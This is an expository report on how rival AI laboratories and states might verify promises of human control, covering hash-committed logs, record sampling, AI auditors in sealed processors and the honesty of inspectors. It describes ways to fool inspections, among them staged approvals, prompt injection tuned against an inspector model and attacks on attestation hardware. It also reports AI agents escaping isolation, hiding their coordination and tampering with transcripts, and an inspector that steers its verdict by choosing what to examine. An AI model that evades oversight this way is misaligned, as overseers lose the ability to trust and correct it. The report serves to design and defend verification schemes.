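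The state would keep its tactics and the technical details of its weapons secret, and could show an inquiry only selected parts of a recording. Gubrud and Altmann expect that anyone who stole the organisation's database would find only "strings of gibberish". This seems too optimistic, because the database would also contain the time of every order, so the thief could learn how many attacks the state had made and when. Showing only part of a recording would require changing the basic scheme, because a single hash can only be checked against the whole recording. The state could hash each segment separately and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, a structure Brömme recommends for large numbers of records. It could then prove that a segment belongs to the sealed recording without showing the rest.

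If the boxes work, the scheme gives good evidence that a command from the control station preceded the shot, but weaker evidence that the operator chose the target. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. An inspector could use the recording to check whether that information was on the screen and for how long, but not whether the operator simply fires whenever the software recommends it.

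A state could also feed the glass box fake video, which is much easier to make now than in 2013. It would need the video ready at the moment of the attack, because the box stores the hash immediately. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and Altmann wants researchers to systematically study possible ways of cheating. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote attacks, and considers lack of political will the main obstacle.

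### Inspecting the weapon itself

Diplomats at the UN talks in 2014 objected that verification would require software inspections that states would never permit. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, answered by pointing to the scheme above. Mittelsteadt instead suggests inspecting much less of the software. Inspectors could examine only the drone subsystem that releases weapons and trace where its commands come from. The drone's other subsystems could stay closed, and inspectors would assume that they contained AI. A checkpoint in the software could accept target coordinates from an AI system but reject any order to fire that came from one.

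The inspectors would keep a hash of the code they had examined to detect later changes. This partly answers Altmann's objection that the owner could replace the software. But a legitimate update would also change the hash, and an owner could install a forbidden version between inspections and remove it before the next one. Mittelsteadt proposes an onboard device that would regularly hash the code and broadcast the result, though nobody had built one when he wrote.

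His other suggestions have clearer weaknesses. Inspectors could look for specialised AI chips, but ordinary processors can also run AI and may be enough for a small drone. They could also monitor a computer's electromagnetic radiation, since a change might reveal new software. In one study, this method detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time, but power lines, radar jamming and wear in the chips can also alter the signal.

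Access is likely to be a problem for all of these methods. According to The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026), even states that buy AI-enabled weapons often cannot independently verify the software functions that affect targeting, and a rival would normally have less access than a customer. Inspecting only one critical part may work better in the company case. An inspector could examine the program that launches training runs and the list of accounts allowed to use it without seeing the laboratory's models or research code.

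### Staged approvals

A laboratory that knows how inspectors detect rubber-stamping can stage its approvals. It could keep the approval page open for ten minutes so the review doesn't look rushed, hold a long meeting about a run it has already decided to start, or have an AI system write the approver's questions. Each would produce a convincing decision record that passes a hash check.

Cigna's spreadsheets were revealing partly because the company kept them to track its doctors' output, not to convince an outsider that the reviews were careful. An inspector should look for other records kept for everyday purposes, such as door-badge data, payroll and the history of who opened which document. To escape notice, a staged approval would have to be consistent with all of them. For example, badge data may show that the approver left the building during the ten minutes the proposal was open on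 their account, or a manager may have sent a message asking for 30 signatures by five o'clock. A determined laboratory could falsify these records too, but it would need the help of more people, any of whom might make a mistake or tell someone.

The laboratory's AI agents, rather than its managers, may falsify the records. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Brömme, an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The investigators also documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts. A laboratory could therefore hand over false records in good faith, so it should store approval logs where its agents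 cannot change them.

### Logs held by someone else

A log is more convincing if the inspected party did not write it and cannot change it. Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They added a second log outside the harness, recording the programs and files the harness used and its exchanges with the model. They then compared the two logs from 84 runs, using rules fixed beforehand. They detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and had no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. The second log also exactly matched the model supplier's own copies of all 708 requests and replies.

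The experiment used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and in the end-user tools the researchers had answered every confirmation request in advance. It is therefore good evidence that a second log can establish what an AI agent did, but it did not test records of human approval.

A model supplier can sometimes infer how much people were involved. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose the targets and gave approval at a few important points. In one example, they spent two to ten minutes on their part, while the AI worked for one to four hours. This is close to what a relying party would want, because the estimate came from outside and didn't need the inspected party's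 help. Several requests a second are strong evidence that nobody was typing them. But Anthropic could see only the use of its own models, so it could have missed hours of discussion elsewhere, and it did not publish the calculation behind its percentages.

Cloud hosts hold another kind of evidence. According to Microsoft's *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025), the company hired a law firm to review a report in The Guardian that an Israeli military unit was using its cloud to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (September 2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some services. The review relied on Microsoft's own business records, including accounts and emails, without opening the customer's files.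 These records showed how much storage the customer used and that it used AI services. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

The case concerned surveillance, not human control, and a host that does not read its customer's files will rarely learn who approved a decision. In the company case, the host can still usefully report when a large computation began. An inspector could compare that time with the hash commitment for the approval, and the laboratory could not change either one.

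Logs kept by outside parties are least available for leading AI developers and armed forces, where rivals may need them most. A leading developer supplies its own models and may own its data centres, while armed forces can run their most sensitive systems on their own networks. A cloud host may also have invested in the developer or answer to the government under inspection. The rivals may therefore have to appoint an independent record-keeper in their agreement.

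### How many records to read

An inspector with a large set of records could read a random sample. If a fraction f of the set shows violations and the inspector reads n records, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − f)^n, the same formula as for planted errors.

| Share of records with a violation | Chance of finding one in 300 records | Chance of finding one in 3,000 records |
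|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

If a fraction f of the records show violations, an inspector must sample about 3/f records at random for a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one. The laboratory must hand over hashes of all its records before the inspector draws the sample, so that it cannot alter the chosen records afterwards without being detected. The formula also holds only if the reader recognises every violation it sees and the records cover all relevant activity.

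If an inspector reads 300 of a laboratory's 100,000 approvals and finds nothing wrong, the true violation rate is probably below 1 per cent, but that could still mean hundreds of decisions that no person made. Even one violation could be serious, such as an unapproved change to a successor. If only one of 10,000 records is bad, an inspector has to read 9,500 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. An inspector who wants to catch very rare violations should therefore read every record.

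One person spending five minutes on each record would need about 21 working weeks to read all 10,000. An AI system could read them much faster, though it would make its own errors. As a compromise, human inspectors could read the record of every large training run and a sample of the records from small ones.

When the inspected party is a state, both secrecy and time limit the sample. A government might let a treaty organisation see 30 recordings of attacks a year but not 300. If violations occur in 1 per cent of attacks, a sample of 30 gives only a 26 per cent chance of catching at least one. The government might allow a larger sample if the inspector worked on government premises and released only a verdict, because the recordings would not have to leave.

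## How an inspection by an AI system would run

An AI inspector has to read a laboratory's confidential records, and the laboratory will refuse unless it is confident the inspector won't pass them on. The rival will not believe the verdict if the laboratory could have swapped or altered the inspector. Some designs address these worries with a contract, and others with special hardware.

### An auditor that both rivals hire

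Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes an inspection by contract. The two parties jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer. The inspection then has four steps:

1. The auditor reviews all of the inspected party's data.
2. It asks for anything that seems important but may be missing.
3. It writes a report that answers the agreed questions. The report also covers how good the auditor's access to the data was and whether anyone tried to distort its conclusions.
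4. Both parties receive the report, and the auditor's operator deletes the data.

The auditor might keep a set of hypotheses and update them as it finds evidence. In the company case, one hypothesis could be that an AI agent approves training runs through a manager's account. If so, the agent probably approved some runs while the manager was on a plane, so the auditor could ask for travel records.

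The statement of what the AI system could access may matter as much as its answers. If the laboratory refused to hand over its staff's messages, a report that every approval was in order should do little to reassure a rival.

The laboratory must still trust whoever runs the auditor's servers to delete the data, and the rival must trust them to run the agreed model. Forethought's more ambitious version would give both parties reasons to trust the hardware itself. That version might one day also send robots to visit the laboratory's offices and interview employees. Interviews could help establish whether people can refuse a run without retaliation. But employees might be no franker with a robot than with a person if they thought their managers would hear what they said.

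This is still a sketch. Forethought orders six coordination technologies roughly by how achievable they are today and puts this one last, because the really useful versions may need to be very reliable. It guesses that legal, financial and supply-chain audits could come first. It also suggests building a system that tries to detect whether its surroundings are real. An AI system inspecting a laboratory's commitments to human control would need this skill, because the laboratory could prepare a whole set of false records for it to find.

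Forethought also warns that companies could use confidential coordination tools to collude. Two laboratories that can privately check each other's promises about training runs could check compliance with a price-fixing deal in the same way.

### Using a model where cryptography costs too much

Some cryptographic methods need no third party. In 1982 Andrew Yao posed the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to learn who is richer without revealing how much they have. Secure multi-party computation lets them calculate the answer jointly while learning nothing else. A related method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets one party prove a statement without revealing the evidence for it.

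These methods suit questions that someone can write as an exact calculation, such as whether an approval came before a training run, which only requires comparing two times. They don't suit the question of whether the approver saw evidence from outside the AI system, because the answer depends on the meaning of documents and messages. In principle, the rivals could answer it by running a whole language model under cryptographic protection, but this is extremely slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a method that needs about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word) with a small model. At that rate, a 500-token assessment of a single approval would take about 42 hours.

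Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, argue that a capable model can act as the trusted third party for such problems. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, what it may read and what it may output. For the millionaires' problem, the model might read two numbers and output only "first" or "second". The arrangement has to meet three requirements:

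- The model keeps nothing from what it reads.
- Information can enter and leave only by agreed routes, and the parties can verify that the agreed model, instructions and limits are in force.
- The model is able to do the task and does it as the parties expect.

One of their examples is close to an inspection of human control. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores passwords safely, and the business wants to protect its secrets. The two agree on a model that reads the code and database and can output only "yes" or "no".

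Shumailov and colleagues accept that this gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, whose security rests on mathematical assumptions. Nobody can fully prove that such a model will answer correctly, partly because ordinary language is too imprecise. The question "Did the approver have enough time?", for example, has no exact meaning until the rivals define "enough time".

They also tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, could check that the points of a network had been coloured with three colours so that no two connected points matched. Across 1,000 random networks, the model was right only 35 per cent of the time, and it recognised just 14 per cent of the valid colourings. Models have improved so much since then that these figures are a poor guide to current ones. A more lasting result is that the model did better at writing a program to check the colouring. An inspector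 should leave exact checks, such as comparing times and hashes, to ordinary code, and use the model to read documents and messages.

### Sealed processors and attestation

The rivals also need to know which model actually ran. A trusted execution environment can help with this. It is a sealed part of a processor that hides its data, even from the owner of the machine, and can prove which program it ran. The proof is called an attestation, and it works as follows:

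1. The relying party sends the chip a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip computes a hash of the program loaded into the sealed area.
3. The chip signs the hash and the nonce with a secret key, which the manufacturer has certified. In symbols, the attestation is σ = Sign(Hash(program), nonce).
4. The relying party checks the signature with a matching public key, and compares the hash with that of the program it agreed to.

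The hash would expose a changed program, and the nonce would expose an old attestation.

Duddu and He extend this to the inspection's result by having the chip sign a hash that ties together the model, its instructions, the data and the output. A laboratory could not then run the agreed model and submit a different model's verdict. The relying party, which would already hold hash commitments to the records, could also check that the inspector read those same records.

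The system works on current hardware. Duddu and He ran it on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, a chip for AI work, and attestation added less than 0.2 per cent to the running time. They cite earlier benchmarks in which using a trusted execution environment added less than 7 per cent overhead. But the models they tested were far smaller than the leading ones and answered questions about short passages from public datasets. Overhead also depends heavily on the hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran AI safety tests in Amazon's sealed environments, which cost 2.2 times as much as using an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as using a graphics chip.

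An attestation helps only a relying party that knows what the program does. A laboratory could attest to its own approval software, but this would mean little to a rival that had never seen the code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests having a language model inside the sealed area read the private code and report on it. The rivals then have to examine only the inspector's program, and the laboratory's code can stay secret.

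The hardware also has weaknesses. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists several that matter for inspections. An attestation covers only what the chip loaded at launch, so a setting outside the measured program, or a later break-in, can change what the program does. People with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its keys, and the inspected party may own the building where the chip is kept. Anyone who controls the manufacturer's keys could forge an attestation for any program without having the chip.

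Researchers have also extracted secrets through side channels, such as how long a chip takes to run a computation or how much power it uses. Duddu and He leave most of these attacks out of their study. Shumailov and colleagues add that the H100 and its successor do not guarantee that data in their memory stays secret, and do not reliably erase it, so an operator would have to isolate the machine and switch it off and on between uses.

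### A plan that both rivals sign

*Auditor-in-a-Box* (Rinberg 2026) describes a "box", a trusted execution environment containing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The box carries out a plan that both parties have signed and releases only the output the plan specifies. Each step of the plan is either a short program, whose exact text both parties sign, or a call to a named model with fixed instructions. The parties encrypt their data so that only the box can read it.

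One party drafts the plan and the other proposes changes, as in a contract negotiation. The hard part is predicting how the model will apply the instructions to records that one side has never seen. The question "Was the approval genuine?" leaves the model to decide what "genuine" means. The question "Before approving, did the person open a test result that the proposing AI system did not write?" requires much less judgement, but a laboratory could satisfy it by having approvers open one such file and close it. The rivals could try each wording on invented approvals, some genuine and some staged, and examine the cases the model gets wrong. Rinberg wants software to make this easier and includes a first attempt in the prototype.

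The prototype runs example plans from start to finish in a real trusted execution environment. In one, a user submits a batch of chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them concerns work. The environment checks that the question is within the agreed scope, sorts the messages and releases only the totals.

Rinberg acknowledges that the system is unfinished. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, a restart may erase the plans, and no opponent has seriously tried to break it. The system is therefore good evidence that the steps work together, but not that they would withstand a determined rival.

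An open-weight model lets both sides study the inspector, but it also lets the laboratory practise deceiving it. The laboratory could hide text in its records that the model treats as an instruction, a trick known as prompt injection, and refine this text on its own copy until it worked. Rinberg proposes that the box choose at random among several models, so that an attacker would have to fool all of them. But an attacker willing to risk failure would need to fool only some. Text that fools two of five equally likely models would succeed 40 per cent of the time. Running all five and taking a majority vote would defeat that attack, but would take five times as much computation. Rinberg would also let each side put its own secret filter in front of the model, which the other side could not practise against.

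Even an honest and capable model may lack the information it needs. In Rinberg's example, working out how a laboratory's scheduling software divides up its computers may require facts that nobody has given the model.

### Appeals and the public ledger

The box will sometimes flag a proper approval. Rinberg would give the flagged party a fixed time to appeal in one of two ways. The party can make a small correction to the data, such as fixing a typing error, and have the box repeat the check. Or it can propose a second question whose answer would explain the flag, for instance by showing that an apparent reference to a public figure is really a product's internal name. The box judges both kinds of appeal under instructions that the two parties have signed, which stop the flagged party from using an appeal to smuggle data out and the other party from using it to widen the inquiry.

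Letting a laboratory correct an approval time after the box has flagged it would allow the tampering that hash commitments are meant to prevent. The rivals should require the laboratory to leave the original record in place and submit the correction separately, with evidence.

Rinberg seems too optimistic in expecting appeals to settle almost any dispute. Rinberg reasons that a wrongly flagged party will have evidence to clear itself and a rightly flagged one will not. But an approver who studied the test results on a colleague's screen may have no way to prove it, and a guilty laboratory may have prepared false evidence in advance.

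Rinberg also argues that a good appeals process lets the box flag records more readily and so miss fewer violations. That is reasonable when there are few records. If the box wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound approvals, a laboratory with 300 of them has to make 15 appeals, but one with 100,000 has to make 5,000.

A dishonest party could keep submitting slightly different appeals until one succeeded. To discourage this, the box records every appeal, and whether it succeeded, in a public ledger that allows additions but no changes. Repeated failures would then be visible, whereas an honest party should appeal only occasionally and succeed on the first try. When an appeal succeeds, the model adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." Because these summaries let some free text out of the box, a laboratory worried about leaks could insist that the model choose from a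 fixed list of reasons instead.

### Classifier, investigator or monitor

The regulator's password check is a fixed classifier, which applies the same instructions to every record and gives one of a few answers. A second type of inspector, the free investigator, decides for itself what to look at. Rowstron built one at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, and described it in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026).

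In Rowstron's system, the relying party has its own AI agent, which splits a broad question into narrow ones and chooses each based on the last answer. The inspector searches the private files and may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", without an explanation. The inspected party limits the number of questions, to 40 for example, and how many times the inspector may request data for each. It also hands over a hash of every file at the start, and the inspection stops if a file does not match its hash. The inspector and the inspected party both sign a running hash of their exchange, so neither can later deny what the inspector saw.

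Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers. The system had to judge whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results. It answered "no" every time Rowstron deliberately gave it the wrong paper. With the right papers, it gave five answers that Rowstron had not expected but judged correct on inspection. These audits took 20 to 85 minutes each. The system also audited an early version of its own code and found that the draft paper described a limit on questions that the code did not yet have. This is encouraging because an inspector of human control has to find the same kind of gap between what a laboratory has written and what it does.

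The system was less consistent when asked for judgements. Three of the questions were only about the code, such as whether it was complete or of production quality, so the answers should not have changed when Rowstron swapped the papers, but 18 of the 63 did. Rivals who use an investigator should therefore ask about facts where they can, and have it make any important judgement more than once.

Rowstron only simulated the trusted execution environment, and the inspector sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for analysis. Rowstron calls using an outside model a significant compromise, made because models small enough to run inside the environment were much less capable. The compromise would be worse when the rivals are companies, since the supplier of the best model might be the rival. Rowstron concedes that the system cannot prevent prompt injection. The system relies on the signed exchange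 to preserve evidence of an attempted attack, which could help in a later lawsuit but would not correct the verdict in time.

The third type, a continuous monitor, checks records as they arrive. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes this for AI companies that monitor their customers' chats for misuse. The company and the customer sign a plan, the box evaluates only queries within the plan's scope, and both parties must sign again to change that scope. A laboratory could likewise send the box each approval as it happens, encrypted so that only the box can read it.

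Forethought sketches a similar system that would compare public institutions' internal records with their public claims and let the institutions rebut any finding. Forethought thinks such a system could be decently reliable today, but that the task is much harder when an institution manipulates its data. Rivals would have to plan for such manipulation.

| | Fixed classifier | Free investigator | Continuous monitor |
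|---|---|---|---|
| What the rivals agree on | Exact instructions and a set of records | Broad questions and a limit on their number | Instructions and the systems to connect |
| When it reports | After the period ends | After it has followed its leads | At fixed intervals, or on finding a violation |
| Main advantage | Both sides can test it beforehand | It can find problems that nobody foresaw | It can catch a breach while there is time to stop it |
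| Main weakness | It misses whatever its instructions leave out | Its judgements may vary | It sees only the systems connected to it |

The three can work together. Rinberg proposes that a human evaluator with wide access to a laboratory work out which questions are worth asking and turn each into a check that the box repeats, perhaps releasing a single yes or no every week. The evaluator would return periodically to look for new questions and confirm that the checks still cover the systems the laboratory actually uses. Even a check that runs perfectly proves only that the monitored activity is as claimed, and cannot rule out other activity. An AI investigator could do part of the evaluator's work, but someone would still have to verify the connections on site.

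### The company case from start to finish

In this invented example, laboratory A has promised laboratory B that a named person will approve every training run and every change to a successor. The two laboratories use a fixed classifier in a box to inspect A's conduct over three months.

They begin with the five questions described earlier and the same three possible answers. An answer of "no" requires records that point to a breach and no credible evidence against one. When they try the draft on 50 invented approvals, the model counts a summary written by a second copy of the proposing AI system as outside evidence. They rewrite the second question to exclude such summaries, then sign the plan.

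A then gives the box the records of 300 approvals, whose hashes B already holds, and the start times of all runs and changes. It also provides the logs of which documents each approver opened, the list of accounts that can launch jobs, and the approvers' calendars and messages. A human evaluator whom both laboratories trust adds the results of two live tests. In one, the approvers caught 17 of 20 planted errors, against an agreed pass mark of 15. In the other, an AI agent tried to launch a small unapproved job and failed.

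Before A's data enters the box, B sends a nonce and checks the attestation. Ordinary code then confirms that all 300 records match their hashes and compares approval times with start times. The model reads the documents and messages linked to each approval. The box flags two cases.

Run 112 has a start time but no approval. A appeals, saying that run 112 was a restart of run 108, which a named person had approved the day before. According to A, run 108 had crashed and the software gave the restart a new number. A proposes a second question, which B accepts as fair, asking whether run 112 continued from the saved state of run 108 with the same code, data and settings. The box compares the hashes, finds that it did, and withdraws the flag. The ledger records an accepted appeal with the reason "Restart of an approved run".

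The approver of run 187 opened only the summary written by the proposing AI system. She appeals, saying she saw the original test results on a colleague's screen. Her calendar shows a 40-minute meeting with that colleague the same morning, but no message mentions the results. The meeting makes her account plausible but doesn't confirm it, so the inspecting AI system changes its answer to "could not determine".

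| Question | Answer before appeals | Answer that B receives |
|---|---|---|
| Did a named person approve each run or change before it began? | No | Yes |
| Did that person see evidence from outside the proposing AI system? | No | Could not determine |
| Did the person have enough time and skill? | Yes | Yes |
| Could the person refuse without suffering for it? | Could not determine | Could not determine |
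| Would a refusal have stopped the run or change? | Yes | Yes |

B sees only the last column, the ledger and a statement that A supplied everything the plan required. It does not learn which approval caused the doubt about the second question. The fourth question stays open because the files show two refusals and no punishment, and the box cannot interview anyone.

B now has to decide whether this is enough reason to keep its own people in charge. The plan should settle in advance what happens after each answer, or B could treat any "could not determine" as an excuse to automate. In this case, that answer might entitle B to have the human evaluator interview the approvers. The plan also needs a deadline for releasing the verdict, because A sees the flags first and could otherwise drag out its appeals or abandon an inspection that was going badly.

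Working prototypes exist for most of what the box would do: attestation, signed plans, reading private files and releasing a short answer. Their published tests used code, sample chats and passages from public datasets, so they offer little evidence about how well a model would judge a laboratory's approvals.

### Inspecting a rival state

Hardware is a bigger obstacle when the parties are states. Rinberg notes that two private users might run the box on Amazon's servers because both trust Amazon, while an inspection between the United States and China would require much more thought about weaknesses in the hardware and software. A government may have physical access to the chips, influence over their manufacturer and an intelligence service to exploit both. The attestation keys for the common chips come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are all American companies, so China would have reason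 to suspect that the United States could forge a verdict. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with the approach is that hardware is difficult to audit, although some commercial products already contain security chips with openly published designs.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design meant to work without a digital chip that both sides trust. The inspected party first hands over signed hashes. A secure evaluation environment later checks a random part of the evidence and releases a result in an agreed format. The parties rely on repeated calculations, cross-checks, physical monitoring, and simple analogue components that both can examine. In a thought experiment that goes further, Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model built directly into a chip. Inspectors would X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints and run it inside a metal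 cage that blocks radio signals. They would be limited to that one model for as long as they used the chip.

For recordings of drone attacks, two governments could apply the same idea with ordinary computers. Each would bring a machine to a guarded room on the inspected government's premises, and both machines would run the signed plan on the same recordings. The governments would accept a verdict only if both machines produced it, so neither would have to trust the other's hardware to give the right answer. The inspected government would then destroy both machines, because the rival's machine might have stored the recordings. The plan would also have to fix the model's random choices, because otherwise the same model could give different answers on the two machines even in an honest inspection.

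## What an honest inspector's report does and does not establish

Suppose laboratory B receives a "yes" to every question about laboratory A, and B is certain that the inspector is honest. B wants to conclude that people at A really make the decisions A promised they would. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The inspector asserts only what it believes.
2. What it believes matches A's records.
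3. The records are authentic.
4. The records are complete.
5. The questions capture what the rivals meant by human control.

The inspector's honesty ensures only the first. The others depend on the inspector's skill, A's conduct and the wording of the agreement.

An honest inspector can misread genuine records. Suppose A's approval log uses Greenwich time, while its scheduling software uses British summer time, which is an hour ahead. The inspector overlooks the difference, sees an approval at 09:50 and a start at 10:00, and sincerely reports that a person approved the run before it began. The run had started 50 minutes before the approval.

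An inspector that reads every record correctly can still be wrong about A if the records are inauthentic or incomplete. They are inauthentic if a manager enters an approval that nobody gave, even if A hands over the hash before the run. They are incomplete if A has a second data centre whose runs never reach the log.

The questions can also leave out something important. Suppose an AI system at A generates 200 ideas for training runs a month and forwards the three it prefers. A named person studies those three carefully, looks at independent test results and sometimes refuses one. The inspector can truthfully answer "yes" to all five questions in the company case, even though no person saw the other 197 ideas. It is arguable whether A has broken its promise, but B probably expected more human control than this.

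An inspector with several parts can mislead even if the part that writes its report is honest. Evans and colleagues imagine a company spokesperson who sincerely tells the public something her colleagues know is false. Similarly, an inspector might use one model to read A's files and another to write the verdict. If the reading model leaves a suspicious message out of its notes, the writing model can honestly report that it knows of nothing suspicious. Any test of honesty should therefore cover the whole inspector.

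### How much a clean report should change B's mind

B will rarely be certain of all five premises, so it has to treat the report as evidence. Suppose B starts out 70 per cent confident that A is keeping its promise. If A is, a clean report appears 95 per cent of the time, because the inspector occasionally flags something innocent. If A is cheating, a clean report still appears 30 per cent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, B's confidence after a clean report should be

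(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.30) = 0.665 / 0.755, or about 88 per cent.

Now suppose that A might be hiding activity from the inspector. If slightly over half of cheating laboratories kept their cheating out of the records entirely, so that their files looked like those of a compliant laboratory, the 30 per cent would rise to 65 per cent. B's confidence would then reach only 77 per cent. The table adds two variations. All the figures are invented.

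| Situation | Clean report if A complies | Clean report if A cheats | B's confidence after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest inspector, no hidden activity | 95% | 30% | 88% |
| 10% chance that the inspector always reports "clean" | 95.5% | 37% | 86% |
| Honest inspector, possible hidden activity | 95% | 65% | 77% |
| The same, but the inspector catches every violation in the records | 95% | 51% | 81% |

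In the earlier example where the slower side might lose a war, a rival had to be more than five sixths (83 per cent) confident before it would keep its own people in charge. With these figures, modest doubt about the inspector's honesty leaves B's confidence above that level, but the possibility of hidden activity takes it below. Even if the inspector read every record it was given without error, B's confidence would stay below that level, because the inspector would still lack the missing records.

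### Accuracy, candour and neutrality

People often use "honest" loosely to cover three other qualities that B would want in an inspector. Suppose the inspector is checking approval times and finds a message in which a manager tells an approver to "sign now, read later".

An inaccurate inspector might mistake the message for a joke and sincerely report that the approver had enough time. An inspector that lacked candour, the habit of volunteering information nobody asked for, might understand the message but leave it out because none of the agreed questions covered it. An inspector that wasn't neutral might look for more such messages at A but not at B. None of the three would have to say anything it believed was false.

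An inspector can lose its neutrality without having any preference of its own. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a blog post, recalls a field experiment in Gujarat, India, in which environmental auditors reported less reliably when the firms they audited chose and paid them. An AI system doesn't need the fee, but the post argues that its context can have a similar effect through which information someone has summarised for it, which facts stand out and what counts as success. If one rival supplies the search tool and the summaries, it has some influence over the verdict even if both rivals chose the model.

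### An honest inspector with its own aims

An inspector might also care what B decides. Training might have left the inspector favoring the company that built it, or with a general wish to calm rivals down. It could pursue such an aim without lying, by choosing what to investigate.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example of how much someone who reports honestly can gain by choosing how to investigate. A judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He must report his findings in full, but he decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run. If his investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of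 the innocent ones, which is 60 per cent of all defendants (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7). Exactly half of those incriminated are guilty, so the judge convicts them all.

The same reasoning applies to B, if it starts 70 per cent confident that its rival is complying and keeps its people in charge only at five sixths or above. A perfect inspection would reassure B 70 per cent of the time. An inspector trying to reassure B more often could choose methods that clear every compliant laboratory but also miss seven fifteenths of the cheats. B would then get a clean report 84 per cent of the time, and each clean report would leave B exactly five sixths confident. Getting B to automate would be easier. Since 70 per cent confidence is not enough for B to keep its people in charge, the inspector could pursue only lines of inquiry that settle nothing and truthfully answer "could not determine".

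A ban on misleading people doesn't clearly rule this out. The judge in the example knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and draws the correct conclusion from it. But if B didn't know how the inspector chose what to read, it would give a clean report too much weight.

### Limiting the inspector's choices

A fixed list of answers prevents the inspector from stressing one finding or playing down another. But an inspector that can answer only "yes", "no" or "could not determine" also can't volunteer important information, such as the manager's message. The rivals could add a question about whether the inspector found anything important that the other questions didn't cover. If the inspector answered "yes", a human evaluator would investigate, and the answer wouldn't reveal the finding to B.

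Limiting the inspector to fixed answers still leaves it free to choose its evidence. The rivals could therefore require it to list what it did not see, including the types of record that A refused to supply and those that the inspector had but did not open. The list would show if the inspector had read the approvals but skipped the messages, though it would omit any records that the inspector didn't know existed. The rivals could also have ordinary code draw the records at random, but an inspector that could not follow its own leads would miss some problems. One compromise is to base the verdict on the random sample and let the inspector read additional records to follow its leads, as long as it still reads the whole sample.

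B could also question the inspector about its report. Evans and colleagues call this truthfulness amplification. A user who trusts a system to answer plain questions truthfully can ask whether its earlier statements were misleading. They suggest questions such as whether the user would change their mind after researching the topic for a day. B could ask, "Would I be less confident in A if I had read everything you read?" An honest inspector that had obscured something important would have to admit it, refuse to answer or say it was unsure.

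Some of these answers are hard to check. If B asks whether the inspector chose any record because it would support a particular conclusion, only the inspector's internal workings could confirm the reply. Evans and colleagues hope that tools for examining a model's internals will eventually help here. Cross-questioning also does little to expose sincere mistakes, because an inspector that misread a time zone may repeat the error in every answer. And A will want to limit the number of questions, since each answer reveals a little more about its files.

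### A second inspector

A second model, from a different developer, might catch what the first one missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI model. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7 per cent of the errors. When a model from another developer did one of the two reviews, the pair found 56.7 per cent. But the pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the outside model, so the outside model may have been a better reviewer. The evidence is also weak because the records of the same-model reviews include no raw output. Song excluded one set of reviews after finding most of its text inside the script that had created the files.

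The main objection to a second inspector is that models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. More accurate inspectors may therefore make fewer mistakes but be less able to catch each other's.

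In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges, and two such models would be equivalent to 1.4. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. The models are no longer the best available. People also often disagreed about the sentences, but judging whether an approver had "enough time" may be just as ambiguous.

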